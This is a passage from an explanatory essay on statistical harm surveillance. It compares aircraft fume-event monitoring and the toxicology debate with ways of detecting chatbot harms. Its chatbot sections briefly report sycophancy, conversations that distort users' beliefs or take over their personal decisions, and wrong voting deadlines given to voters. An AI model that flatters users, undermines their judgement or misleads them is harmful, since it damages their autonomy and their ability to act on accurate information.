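Language models classify reports fairly well when researchers fix the categories in advance. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to classify the responses to 1,060 AI incidents. On a sample of 200, the model matched human labels 87% of the time for the type of action and 79% for who was responsible. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) found agreement of 87% to 93% between the best models and an expert standard.

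Even an accurate model can weaken a signal when the complaint is rare. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the sleep complaints in the original table and mislabels 2% of the other complaints as sleep complaints. It would be right about 98% of the time, but it would count 45 sleep complaints for Chatbot A and 357 for the other chatbots. More than half of those 357 would be errors, and the PRR would fall from 4 to 2.4.

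Results are less consistent when software has to create the categories. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) used language models to group errors in machine-written text, and the groups closely matched a human's for some datasets but poorly for others. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) used models to label themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. Merging the labels into clusters made them match the human researchers' themes less well.

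Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, tried clustering on real complaints. A US hospital system had given doctors software that listens to appointments and writes the notes. Of 50,123 appointments, 467 produced written feedback, all from 55 of the 470 doctors. After removing comments unrelated to safety, the researchers found that the largest cluster, with 72 comments, concerned wrong drug names, doses and instructions.

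The next largest cluster, with 67 comments, concerned sleep medicine. Most of these seem to have come from one prolific sleep specialist, so the cluster doesn't show that the software was especially bad at sleep medicine. Limiting each doctor to ten comments shrank the cluster but didn't eliminate it. The first round of clustering also classified 148 of the 467 comments as noise, although some clearly described safety problems.

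### Categories and products that change

A monitoring system for chatbots also has to handle new kinds of complaint. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises its own categories, tested on 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The software learned a set of topics from early posts, and a sequential test checked whether those topics still described new posts adequately. If they didn't, the software learned a new set. Other tests checked whether chosen topics had become more common. An analyst could restart the tests whenever OpenAI released a new model.

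Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy began to rise after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The system could have raised an alert by 29 October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged any effect on users' mental health. However, that alert depended on topics the software had learned in April 2024. The therapy topic from March 2023 fitted later posts too poorly to trigger any alert.

The researchers also had the benefit of hindsight when they chose to monitor posts about therapy. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time, but in 2024 an analyst could easily have taken that for good news. The therapy posts showed a change in use, which may or may not have been harmful. About 20% of them told personal stories of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts.

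The same forum shows how one event can crowd out other complaints. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, posts rose from a typical 125 a day to about 700, and over the first week 27% of them complained about the new model or the loss of the old one. An unrelated problem that was just as common as before would have made up a smaller share of posts that week.

Product updates also make individual complaints harder to interpret. Someone who blames a chatbot for six months of bad sleep may have used several versions without knowing it, so an analyst can't attribute the complaint to any one version.

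### When everyone uses similar products

Drug databases cover thousands of dissimilar products, which provide a broad background for comparison, but most chatbots work in much the same way. If they all disturb sleep equally, each will have a PRR of 1 when compared with the others, even if many people sleep badly. An analyst could compare chatbots with other software, such as games or search engines, but people complain about those for different reasons and through different channels. Many people also use several chatbots and may blame the one they remember best.

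### Faked reports

Fake complaints affect the ratio in the same way as publicity. In the example of Chatbot A, a rival could create the signal with 30 false complaints about sleep, and the developer could hide a real signal with 1,500 trivial complaints about something else. Language models can write all of these complaints within minutes, each worded differently. The sequential test is even easier to manipulate because it treats every report as independent. Five fake sleep complaints in a row would multiply the score by 32, enough to raise an alarm.

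Dai, Raji and colleagues acknowledge the danger and compare it to review bombing, in which crowds flood a product's page with hostile reviews. They list verifying a sample as one option for dealing with unreliable reports. Checking reports is easier for fume events, because the airline knows who was on each aircraft. An outside body that receives an anonymous complaint about a chatbot can ask for the conversation, but only the developer can confirm that it took place.

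### What to do about a signal

Evans and colleagues' method produced 481 signals for 15 newly marketed drugs between 1996 and 1998. On closer examination, 70% were already known side effects. Another 13% were probably due to the illness the drug was meant to treat. The remaining 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further evaluation.

A signal therefore justifies an investigation but doesn't establish that the product is at fault. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns that using such ratios to infer causes or calculate how common a reaction is may cause unjustified alarm. The regulator should read the 40 complaints about Chatbot A, remove duplicates and compare their dates with news stories and software updates. If the signal remains, it would be reasonable to ask the developer for usage data and pay for a proper study, but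 premature to tell the public that Chatbot A harms people's sleep.

The regulator should also ask whether people had trouble sleeping before they started using the chatbot. If most did, that could explain why Chatbot A attracts so many sleep complaints, but the chatbot could still be keeping them awake for longer.

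## Measuring harm directly instead of waiting for reports

Even good statistical methods can't find a harm in reports if nobody reports it. In active surveillance, investigators look for harm themselves by sampling, testing or linking records, so detection doesn't depend on victims noticing a harm or suspecting the right cause. But investigators still have to look in the right place, at the right moment and often enough. The best-known study of cabin air failed to do this for fume events.

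### A hundred flights without a major fume event

In the study that the UK government commissioned from Cranfield University, a researcher sat in the cockpit on each of 100 flights (Crump, Harrison and Walton, 2011, *Aircraft Cabin Air Sampling Study*). One instrument measured organic vapours every second, while others tracked ultrafine particles and carbon monoxide. The researcher also pumped air through collection tubes at set points in the flight, and took an extra sample whenever a reading changed or somebody reported a smell. To avoid bias, one contractor took the samples on each flight and a different one, who knew little about where they came from, analysed them.

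The researchers took 30 extra samples, which contained no more of the target chemicals than routine samples from the same phase of flight. But none of the 100 flights had an event that triggered an airline's formal reporting procedure. In *Cranfield University cabin air research*, Theresa Villiers (2011), a transport minister, told Parliament she hoped the study would provide reassurance. FlightGlobal went further and reported that Cranfield had found fume events to be harmless, but the study couldn't have shown this because no major fume event occurred during it.

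If events occur on a fraction p of flights, the chance that n flights include none is (1 − p)ⁿ, and a 95% chance of catching at least one requires about 3/p flights. The table applies both formulas to several published rates.

| Frequency of events | Chance of none in 100 flights | Flights needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 95% | 6,000 |
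| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 30,000 (the FAA's upper figure) | 99.7% | 90,000 |

By the same rule, 100 flights without an event prove little. With 95% confidence, they rule out only rates above about 3%, or 30,000 per million, which is far above even the higher published estimates of about 800 to 1,000 per million.

Even 6,000 flights may be too few. Bagshaw puts the rate of oil smells at one in 2,000, and major events are presumably rarer. Yet crew and researchers described an oily smell in 26 of the questionnaires they filled in after the Cranfield flights. The one-in-2,000 rate therefore makes sense only for smells that somebody considers worth reporting.

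The questionnaires were arguably the most successful part of the study, because asking everyone revealed far more than the airlines' own systems did. Crew and researchers returned 552 questionnaires, and 60 of them, from 38 flights, mentioned a smell. None of these smells had led to a formal report, though many were trivial or came from the toilets.

The air sampling had other weaknesses. An earlier trial had recorded a burst of particles that lasted only a few seconds, and a five-minute tube sample dilutes a five-second burst 60-fold. The cockpit was also so cramped that alcohol vapour from the particle counter probably set off the vapour detector, which may explain several of its highest readings. The carbon monoxide monitor failed on ten flights and apparently malfunctioned on nine more.

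Smell was a poor guide to when to take a sample. The highest reading of TOCP, a neurotoxic form of TCP, came from a routine sample on a flight where nobody reported a smell. That reading was below the workplace limit.

### The alternatives proposed in 2013

The Committee on Toxicity's *Position Paper on Cabin Air*, which followed two meetings in 2013, suggests other ways to study fume events.

The first is a battery-powered particle counter that runs continuously and switches on other instruments when a fume event begins. No researcher would need to be on board, but catching a major event would still take many aircraft and flights and could cost more than £10 million. The committee noted that the cost would fall if researchers could induce fume events or find circumstances where they were much more common. For instance, if some aircraft had an event on one flight in 100, 300 flights would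 be enough. The results would show what people breathe during an event, but not how often events happen across the fleet.

The second proposal is to wait for a fume event and then collect urine, and possibly blood, from the crew within 48 hours. This avoids sampling thousands of uneventful flights. An earlier study tested urine from crew who reported fumes on their last flight and found no TOCP above the detection limit. But this method still relies on crew noticing fumes, and a negative result could mean the exposure was small, the sample was taken too late, or the laboratory tested for the wrong chemical.

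The third is a case-control study, which compares flights that had fume events with a sample of flights that didn't. Airlines would record a few facts about every flight, such as the age and service history of the engines. Analysts would then link the full records only for the flights with fumes and at most a few hundred others. Suppose 40% of the flights with fumes, but 20% of the others, took place soon after an engine service. The odds ratio would be (0.4/0.6)/(0.2/0.8), or about 2.7. Because fume events are rare, they were about 2.7 times as likely soon after a service as at other times.

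Such a study could identify the conditions that lead to fume events, but not whether the fumes make people ill. It also needs accurate start times for the events. An earlier analysis of oil smells in cockpits lacked information about when the smells began, so unusual engine settings could have been the pilot's response to a smell rather than its cause. The committee therefore wanted to use only settings recorded before the smell began.

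The Committee on Toxicity's *Non-technical Summary to COT Statement 2024/03* (2024) acknowledges that none of this had closed the gap in data on fume events.

### What sensor trials have found

Experiments now support the committee's idea of using particles as a trigger. Fox and Jones found that as little as one part per million of engine oil by mass clearly changes ultrafine particle levels, and that instruments costing under $10,000 can detect the particles. Carbon monoxide remains a poor marker, although an earlier trial for the Federal Aviation Administration detected it in bleed air with a highly sensitive sensor.

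A particle counter would also produce false alarms and miss some events:

- Exhaust from other aircraft and ground vehicles contains similar particles. A carbon dioxide sensor can identify it, because exhaust contains far more carbon dioxide than oil fumes do.
- Old oil on the inside of the ducts evaporates when they heat up, and can resemble a new leak for up to half an hour.
- Hydraulic fluid barely raises the count of ultrafine particles.

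Sensors are also unlikely to detect oil at lower concentrations than the most sensitive noses on board can. Fox and Jones base this on informal comparisons, not a proper smell test. But sensors, unlike people, don't get used to a smell, so they might detect a leak that worsens slowly during a flight.

The next step would be to put sensors on passenger flights. Fox and Jones suggest moving ten sets between aircraft for a year, at a cost of roughly $3.9 million. They adapted this estimate from a 2013 plan to monitor 10,000 flights. If events occur on one flight in 1,000, researchers should catch about ten. If they occur on one in 10,000, researchers should expect to catch one, with a 37% chance of catching none. Fox and Jones suggest favouring aircraft with a history of unexplained fumes.

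Congress had already given the Federal Aviation Administration the option of running a pilot programme. In a report to Congress, the Federal Aviation Administration (2020) declined, saying a pilot would add time and cost and duplicate the industry's work. Yet the same report acknowledges that no manufacturer had completed a study of the sensors' effectiveness or reliability. Three of the four manufacturers the agency consulted had replied, and only one had done any flight tests, which were limited.

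Researchers can avoid the long wait for fumes by creating them. Fraunhofer IBP's *Characterizing air pollution in aircraft cabins* (2025) describes a German simulator that adds measured amounts of oil to hot compressed air. Researchers can run it as often as they like to find out which chemicals form, but it can't show how often real engines leak or how much oil reaches the crew.

### AI companies that analyse their own traffic

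AI companies can search millions of past conversations for rare events, so they don't have to be measuring when one happens. Their main difficulty is recognising which conversations show harm.

The 0.15% figure for signs of suicidal planning comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company wrote detailed guides to different kinds of sensitive conversation, had clinicians review them, and estimated how common each kind was in real traffic.

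| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI calls these estimates initial and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. The estimates also don't show whether the same people appear every week. The share of users affected over a year would be 0.15% if they do, and about 7.5% if each week's group were an independent draw from all users.

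In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure something closer to harm. The team, which included Anthropic employees, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from a week in December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over decisions that depend on personal values. They used Clio, an automated tool that summarises groups of similar conversations so that researchers don't have to read the originals.

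Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe problem, but it appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and seemed to send them word for word. Some users later regretted sending messages written by Claude and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

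The researchers also studied conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, particularly after May 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave these potentially harmful conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on user approval would have drawn the wrong conclusion, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update.

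The study mostly measures potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user believed or did afterwards. Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations, so they couldn't see dependence develop over months. They also chose not to count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless people need that skill to understand the world or act on their values.

### Why most alarms can be false

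Software that looks for a rare problem can be highly accurate overall and still be wrong about most of the users it flags. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the users who are at risk (its sensitivity) and ignores 99% of those who aren't (its specificity). The table shows the results for a million users, 0.15% of whom are at risk.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
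| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the alarms (1,350 of 11,335) are right. If the company published the share of users flagged, it would report 1.13%, more than seven times the true figure. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but its announcement gives no error rates for its classifiers. Outsiders therefore can't judge how accurate its 0.15% is.

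Whether 12% is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. Showing a helpline number to seven people who don't need it for every one who does would do little harm, but calling the police to their homes would be indefensible.

### Checking a sample by hand

If the company knows its classifier's error rates, it can correct the total with a formula:

true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

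Here that gives (0.01134 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.15%. But the result is very sensitive to the specificity. If the company assumed a specificity of 98.9% instead of 99%, it would get 0.04%, about a quarter of the right answer.

Having people check a random sample of the alarms is safer. If reviewers read 1,000 alarms and find 119 genuine, the company can estimate that 11.9% of all 11,335 alarms are genuine, or about 1,350. Because of chance, the estimate would typically fall between about 1,120 and 1,580.

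The missed cases are harder to count. Only about one in 6,600 unflagged users is at risk, so reviewers who checked 1,000 of them would probably find none at risk. That result would be compatible with up to about 3,000 missed cases per million users, when the real number is 150.

Reviewers can do better by sampling mostly from users who scored just below the alarm threshold. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged users include 120 of the 150 missed cases. A random sample of 1,000 from this group should contain about 12, which gives an estimate of 120 when multiplied by ten. Reviewers would still need a smaller sample of the remaining unflagged users, in case the classifier gives low scores to a kind of distress it can't recognise.

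Human reviewers make mistakes as well. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether a chatbot's replies to distressed users were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. Having several people judge each case would reduce individual errors, but it wouldn't fix a definition they each interpret differently.

### What logging costs in privacy

Checking 1,000 alarms means letting strangers read the private conversations of about 119 people who may be in crisis and 881 who aren't. Finding the missed cases means reading the conversations of many more people who triggered no alarm. Detecting dependence would require the company to keep months of each person's conversations and link them together, so a leak would reveal much more.

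People who know that a reviewer could read their conversations may stop confiding in the chatbot. The measured rate of distress would then fall even if nobody felt better, and some users might lose a source of support.

Sharma and colleagues state that nobody viewed user data without permission. This protects users, but if reviewers can check only conversations that people have agreed to share, they can't sample all users at random, and people who share may differ from those who don't. A company could reduce the risks by deleting the text after classifying it and keeping only the counts. But it then couldn't reclassify old conversations under a better definition, so it couldn't use that definition to compare this year with last. These trade-offs exist no matter who controls the logs.

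### Testing chatbots with scripted questions

Outsiders can measure a chatbot's behaviour without seeing anyone's conversations by asking it questions themselves. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, asked seven AI products real voters' questions. The US public radio network NPR reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

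In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's story, 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If the testers asked every product the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

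Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The objection is reasonable because the same model can behave differently inside a finished product, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections, and OpenAI also disputed part of the findings.

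This kind of test works well for questions about voting deadlines because they have official answers. It doesn't show how many voters asked such questions, how they phrased them, or whether anyone missed a deadline as a result. The average also gives each product equal weight if the testers asked each the same number of questions, although far more people use ChatGPT than Copilot. Emotional dependence has no official answer to check against, and a single scripted question can't reproduce a relationship that develops over thousands of messages.

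Companies also use scripted tests, and OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison between test results and real use. On difficult test conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% to 92% between two versions of GPT-5, so the share that fell short dropped 89%, from 73% to 8%. The table compares such reductions with OpenAI's estimates for real traffic.

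| Subject of conversation | Reduction in scripted tests | Reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 94% | 80% |

In two of the three areas, progress looked greater in the scripted tests than in real traffic. OpenAI chose unusually difficult test conversations, so some mismatch is unsurprising, and the real-traffic figures depend on classifiers that make errors. A company that ran only the scripted tests could not have discovered the difference.

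### Surveys and panels

Mengesha and colleagues argue that when harms are too diffuse or private for people to report, investigators need surveys as well as data from companies. In one survey they cite, 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information by December 2025, twice the share in 2024. In another, from autumn 2025, 35% of adults under 50 said they used AI at least weekly for mental health support. These surveys show how many people are exposed, but not whether using AI left them better or worse off.

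A panel study questions the same people repeatedly, so it can detect gradual change. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that dependence and loss of skill build up over months and that no test before release can detect them. It suggests tracking how well people perform a task without AI, how quickly they can end a conversation with a chatbot, and how much time they spend with it compared with other people. It acknowledges that nobody has systematically documented the loss of professional judgement among young adults who rely on AI early in their careers.

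Panels are much better at detecting common harms than rare ones. Suppose researchers follow 2,000 users of the imaginary chatbot that gives one person in 100,000 a bout of sleeplessness each week. In a year they would observe 104,000 person-weeks and expect about one case caused by the chatbot, which no analysis could pick out from about 104 ordinary bouts of bad sleep. But if regular use made a tenth of the panel noticeably worse at writing or arithmetic, that would be 200 people, and repeated tests could reveal the decline.

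People who drop out can distort the result. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 people, or 5%, become dependent on the chatbot. Half of them leave the panel, perhaps because they no longer want to answer questions about their habits, while only a fifth of the others do. The researchers will then find 50 dependent users among the remaining 1,570, or 3.2%. They could correct for this by tracking down a random sample of those who left.

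Panel members could also agree to share their conversation logs. Researchers could then see both how people used the chatbot and how they fared afterwards, which they can't learn from the company's traffic data or a survey alone. But people with the most to hide would be the least likely to volunteer.

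## How causation was argued over cabin air

Even perfect measurements of an exposure and an illness wouldn't show that one causes the other. The two sides in the cabin air dispute disagree more about causation than about the basic facts. In 2013 the Committee on Toxicity accepted that engine oil contaminates cabin air. It also accepted that some crew members have fallen ill, sometimes severely, around the time they noticed fumes, and that others have long-term disabling illnesses that they blame on the air.

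The dispute is about what connects the fumes with the illness. Chemicals from the oil may be poisoning people, or the expectation of harm may be making them ill (the nocebo effect). Some long-term illnesses may also be unrelated to fumes but blamed on them, because people who fall ill naturally search their memories for a cause.

### Three reviews by one committee

The Committee on Toxicity's first review began with evidence from the pilots' union BALPA, which believed oil fumes were making its members ill. The committee said its staff went through more than 400 references and a union database of 770 reports. Headache was the most common neurological complaint, mentioned in about 14% of the reports on the BAe 146 and 10% of those on the Boeing 757. The committee pointed out that such symptoms are common in healthy people, including volunteers given a placebo in drug trials.

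The medical tests were also weak evidence. A psychologist examined 18 volunteer pilots and found signs of mental impairment, but the pattern differed from pilot to pilot and there was no control group. Blood and fat samples from 20 pilots seemed to contain high levels of solvents, but nobody had established how precise the measurements were. The committee could not conclude that cabin air caused illness, but it found an association plausible because symptoms closely followed the fumes in a number of incidents. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *First Report* (2007) also described the link as unproven and called for high-priority research to settle the matter "one way or another".

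| Year | What the committee considered | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | The union's evidence that fumes make pilots ill | No causal conclusion is possible, but an association is plausible |
| 2013 | Four government-funded projects and recent papers on pollutants in cabin air | A toxic mechanism is unlikely, but can't confidently be ruled out |
| 2024 | Whether chemicals in cabin air could harm health in the long term | The reported concentrations are unlikely to cause harm |

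The Committee on Toxicity was answering different questions over time, so the table is not evidence of steadily growing reassurance. In 2007 the committee was mainly concerned with fume events, whereas in 2024 it assessed chemicals at published concentrations, which came mostly from normal flights. It acknowledged this difference and added that it had not reviewed the causes of long-term illness in crews. Its 2024 conclusion is therefore compatible with the 2007 one.

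### The argument from dose

The strongest argument against poisoning is that the measured doses are too small. The 2013 position paper compares the highest reading of TOCP, a neurotoxic form of the oil additive TCP, with the short-term workplace limit. The reading was 22.8 micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³), less than a thirteenth of the limit, which is 300 µg/m³ averaged over 15 minutes.

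A short burst could be far more concentrated than the readings, but the limit is a 15-minute average of 300 µg/m³, so only an extreme burst would exceed it. If all the exposure came in one minute, the concentration would have to reach 300 × 15, or 4,500 µg/m³, about 200 times the highest reading of 22.8 µg/m³. For the same reason, it matters little that air samples smooth out short peaks. If the highest reading came from a five-minute sample and the air was clean for the next ten minutes, the 15-minute average was only 7.6 µg/m³, however brief the burst.

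The committee's second argument concerned the pattern of symptoms. Too much TCP should cause delayed damage to the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, but crews more often report headaches, nausea, dizziness, chest pain and breathing problems soon after an event. The committee also thought these symptoms were too varied for a poison, since toxic effects tend to be more specific. The argument about variety is less convincing for fumes that contain hundreds of compounds.

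In 2024 the committee considered mixtures directly. It had data on 43 volatile organic compounds, and for 37 of them it found a higher average in at least one other form of transport or workplace. It combined the remaining six in a hazard index:

hazard index = sum of (concentration ÷ level at which no harm is expected)

For octanal, the largest contributor, the calculation is 4.2 µg/m³ ÷ 1,300 µg/m³, or 0.0032. The total for all six was 0.0061. An index below 1 means no harm is expected, even from the combination, and all six concentrations would have to rise about 160-fold for the total to reach 1. (The committee's table gives a figure for hexanoic acid that is ten times too high, but the total is correct.) The method is cautious because it adds effects on different parts of the body.

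None of the six compounds is an organophosphate like TCP. For organophosphates, the committee relied partly on a risk assessment that estimated exposure to TOCP at 2,500 times lower than the tolerable intake. It also considered two studies of crews' health. Neither measured exposure to organophosphates directly, but both used indirect indicators of it and found no association with impaired thinking.

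These arguments make it unlikely that the measured chemicals poison anyone on a normal flight. They are much weaker for fume events, on which data were still scarce in 2024, as the committee acknowledged. Bagshaw (2013) describes one of the few fume events measured in flight, on a Boeing 757. Levels of TCP and a related chemical were slightly raised but far below workplace limits. That is reassuring about one event, but it doesn't show what happens when a seal fails completely.

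### Whether TOCP is the right chemical

Furlong, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating biomarkers of exposure to jet aircraft oil fumes using mass spectrometry*, argue that TOCP is the wrong chemical to worry about. TCP comes in several forms, which differ in where certain groups of atoms attach. Forms with at least one ortho attachment may make up no more than 0.2% of the TCP in engine oil, and the researchers estimate that TOCP, which has three ortho attachments, makes up less than a millionth of that 0.2%. Forms with only one are far more common, and an experiment published in 1958 found them ten times as toxic as TOCP.

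This estimate is incompatible with the reading of 22.8 µg/m³ if the TOCP came from such oil. TOCP would make up less than two parts per billion of the TCP, so a cubic metre of air with that much TOCP would also contain more than 11 kilograms of TCP, roughly ten times the weight of the air. The laboratory may have misidentified the chemical, the TOCP may have come from elsewhere, or the estimate of the oil's composition may be badly wrong. In 2013 the committee had described the quality assurance in that sampling study as "less than desirable". The reading is therefore an unreliable basis for the dose argument, though the true exposure was not necessarily higher.

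Furlong and colleagues agree with the committee that crews don't report the delayed nerve damage typical of TOCP. But they conclude that this damage is the wrong thing to look for, because the oil contains almost no TOCP and crews complain mainly of effects on the brain. This reply is reasonable, but it means campaigners can't use the Prohibition-era poisonings as direct evidence about engine oil, because it was TOCP that crippled those victims.

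Some evidence suggests that other forms are harmful. In one experiment that Furlong and colleagues cite, rats breathed heated additives for four hours. TOCP reduced the activity of an enzyme linked to nerve damage by more than 86%, but a commercial additive containing very little TOCP still reduced it by 49%. *Xenobiotic Hazards in Aircraft Cabin Air* adds that workers in TCP factories suffered toxic injuries from inhaling it, and that TCP is generally more toxic when inhaled than when swallowed. Inhaled additives can therefore do harm at some dose, but the dose crews receive in a severe fume event is still unknown.

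The mixture may also contain toxic compounds that form when the oil is heated. Furlong and colleagues cite a laboratory test in which oil heated to 350°C produced 634 distinct signals, only 170 of which the analysts could identify. One compound of particular concern is TMPP, which disrupts signalling in the brain. It can form when TCP reacts with the base of some oils at 250°C or above, and engine air can reach such temperatures. But in 2007 the Committee on Toxicity noted that experiments under realistic conditions had not produced TMPP, and that filters and wall swabs from Boeing 757s had contained TCP but no TMPP.

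### The Bradford Hill considerations

In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. An association can be causal without satisfying all nine. In 2017 David Gee, of Brunel University, applied them to cabin air in a table that Burdon and colleagues reprint. The version here adds the question behind each consideration.

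| Consideration | Question | Gee's answer for cabin air |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the illness among exposed people? | Case studies and clinical data show clear effects in a significant proportion |
| Consistency | Do different investigators find the same thing in different places? | The findings fit the known effects of organophosphates, across aircraft types and countries |
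| Specificity | Does the exposure lead to a particular illness? | It leads to a syndrome with common neurological and respiratory symptoms |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Yes, and nobody reported the syndrome before aircraft used bleed air |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure cause more illness? | Often, but low doses also have effects |
| Plausibility | Is there a credible mechanism? | Yes, from the known effects of organophosphates and other contaminants |
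| Coherence | Does the explanation fit with other knowledge? | Animal and human data support it |
| Experiment | Does removing the exposure help? | Some effects are reversible, especially after acute exposure |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures cause similar harm? | Pesticides, leaded petrol, tobacco smoke and others have relevant features |

Gee concluded that the evidence was fair and that a causal link was more likely than not. His case is strongest on plausibility, since nobody disputes that some of these chemicals are toxic at a high enough dose. Temporality and experiment are less useful than they appear, because the smell of oil also precedes the illness and disappears when people leave the aircraft, so a nocebo effect would satisfy both equally well. People who stop flying also escape night shifts and jet lag, which could explain why they improve.

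Strength of association is the weakest entry, because case studies can't show how much more common an illness is among exposed people than among similar people who weren't exposed. Gee's answer on the biological gradient is also hard to test. If severe illness after a large dose supports the theory, and illness after a small dose supports a "non-linear" version of it, almost no result would count against the theory.

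Comparing pilots with cabin crew is a fairer test of the gradient. According to Furlong and colleagues, pilots are generally exposed to more contamination because the cockpit gets a higher flow of air. Yet the studies that the Committee on Toxicity reviewed in 2007 found more symptoms among cabin crew. This counts somewhat against poisoning, but cabin crew also do more physical work, and pilots have more reason to hide symptoms because they could lose their licence.

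The same review found more symptoms on long flights than short ones, and on night flights than daytime ones. These patterns suggest confounding, a misleading association caused by a third factor that affects both exposure and harm. Someone who flies long routes breathes more cabin air but also loses more sleep. *Health Implications of Shift Work in Airline Pilots and Cabin Crew* lists further strains, including low humidity (about 16%) and raised ozone, which can both irritate the airways. It also lists contaminated air as a hazard, and several of these factors could be harming crews at once.

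### The case series and its critics

Much of the clinical evidence comes from collections of cases. In *Aerotoxic Syndrome*, Michaelis, Burdon and Howard (2017) combined a survey of BAe 146 pilots with an analysis of 15 suspected fume incidents. They found similar symptoms in both, and argued that these matched the known effects of chemicals in the fluids. The strongest feature of the case series is that several people had symptoms in most of the incidents, since unrelated illnesses would seldom strike several people on one flight.

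The Aerospace Medical Association (2017) and four other aviation medicine bodies objected in a letter to the journal. Only 14% of the pilots had responded to the survey. If half of those had been ill, the share among all the pilots could have been anywhere from 7% to 93%, depending on the health of those who didn't reply. The five bodies also complained that the paper didn't explain how the researchers had chosen the 15 incidents or which ones they had left out. If they picked incidents partly because people fell ill, the high number of illnesses would prove little. Michaelis and colleagues had claimed that the evidence met Bradford Hill's criteria, but the five bodies replied that it met few of them.

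These criticisms are sound, but the letter went further and suggested that toxins in cabin air don't explain the illness, citing several major studies that had found no toxic substances at levels approaching clinical significance. It didn't address the shortage of measurements from fume events. In a letter to the trade magazine Aircraft Interiors International, the three researchers said they had answered the criticisms line by line.

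A later medical protocol by Burdon and colleagues could make new cases more informative by setting out what to do during the flight, immediately afterwards and at follow-up. If every clinic used the same tests at the same intervals, researchers could at least compare patients with one another. To find out whether fumes had caused the abnormalities, clinics would also have to examine crew members who hadn't been exposed, preferably without the examiner knowing who had been.

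### Susceptibility and blood tests

Most people on the same flight stay well, which is puzzling if the fumes are poisonous. Supporters of the toxic explanation reply that people differ in how well they neutralise organophosphates. Furlong and colleagues cite a study of 12 people in which the activity of one family of protective liver enzymes varied between five-fold and 45-fold. They also describe a couple who sat together on a flight in 2008. Blood tests later showed almost identical changes in both, but the wife developed lifelong tremors while the husband had no symptoms.

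Such differences could matter, because a 13-fold safety margin would not protect somebody 45 times as sensitive as average. But the body has several defences, so a large difference in one enzyme needn't produce an equally large difference in sensitivity. The argument could also be circular if the only evidence that someone is susceptible is that they fell ill. Researchers could avoid this by measuring the enzymes in a large group of crew members and then following them to see whether those with low enzyme activity became ill more often after fume events.

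In *Aerotoxic Syndrome*, Ramsden (2025) suggests that up to half the population might be susceptible, and infers from a Dutch survey of passengers that up to half of all flights may make people feel unwell to some degree. But people feel unwell after flights for many reasons, and if susceptibility were that common, it would no longer explain why so few passengers fall seriously ill.

A reliable blood test would at least establish who had been exposed. Furlong and colleagues tried to develop one using butyrylcholinesterase, a blood enzyme that organophosphates attach to. They analysed blood from 81 people who had reported exposure to fumes (37 cabin crew, 26 pilots and 18 passengers) and from 25 people who hadn't flown for at least three months. They looked for the chemical attachments that TCP forms on the enzyme in a test tube, but found none in the people who had reported exposure.

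Instead they found an unexpected attachment, apparently a product of the body's own metabolism.

| Group | People | Average share of the enzyme altered |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed before 2013 | 59 | 4.84% |
| Exposed from 2016 to 2024 | 16 | 0.55% |
| Not recently flown | 25 | 0.50% |

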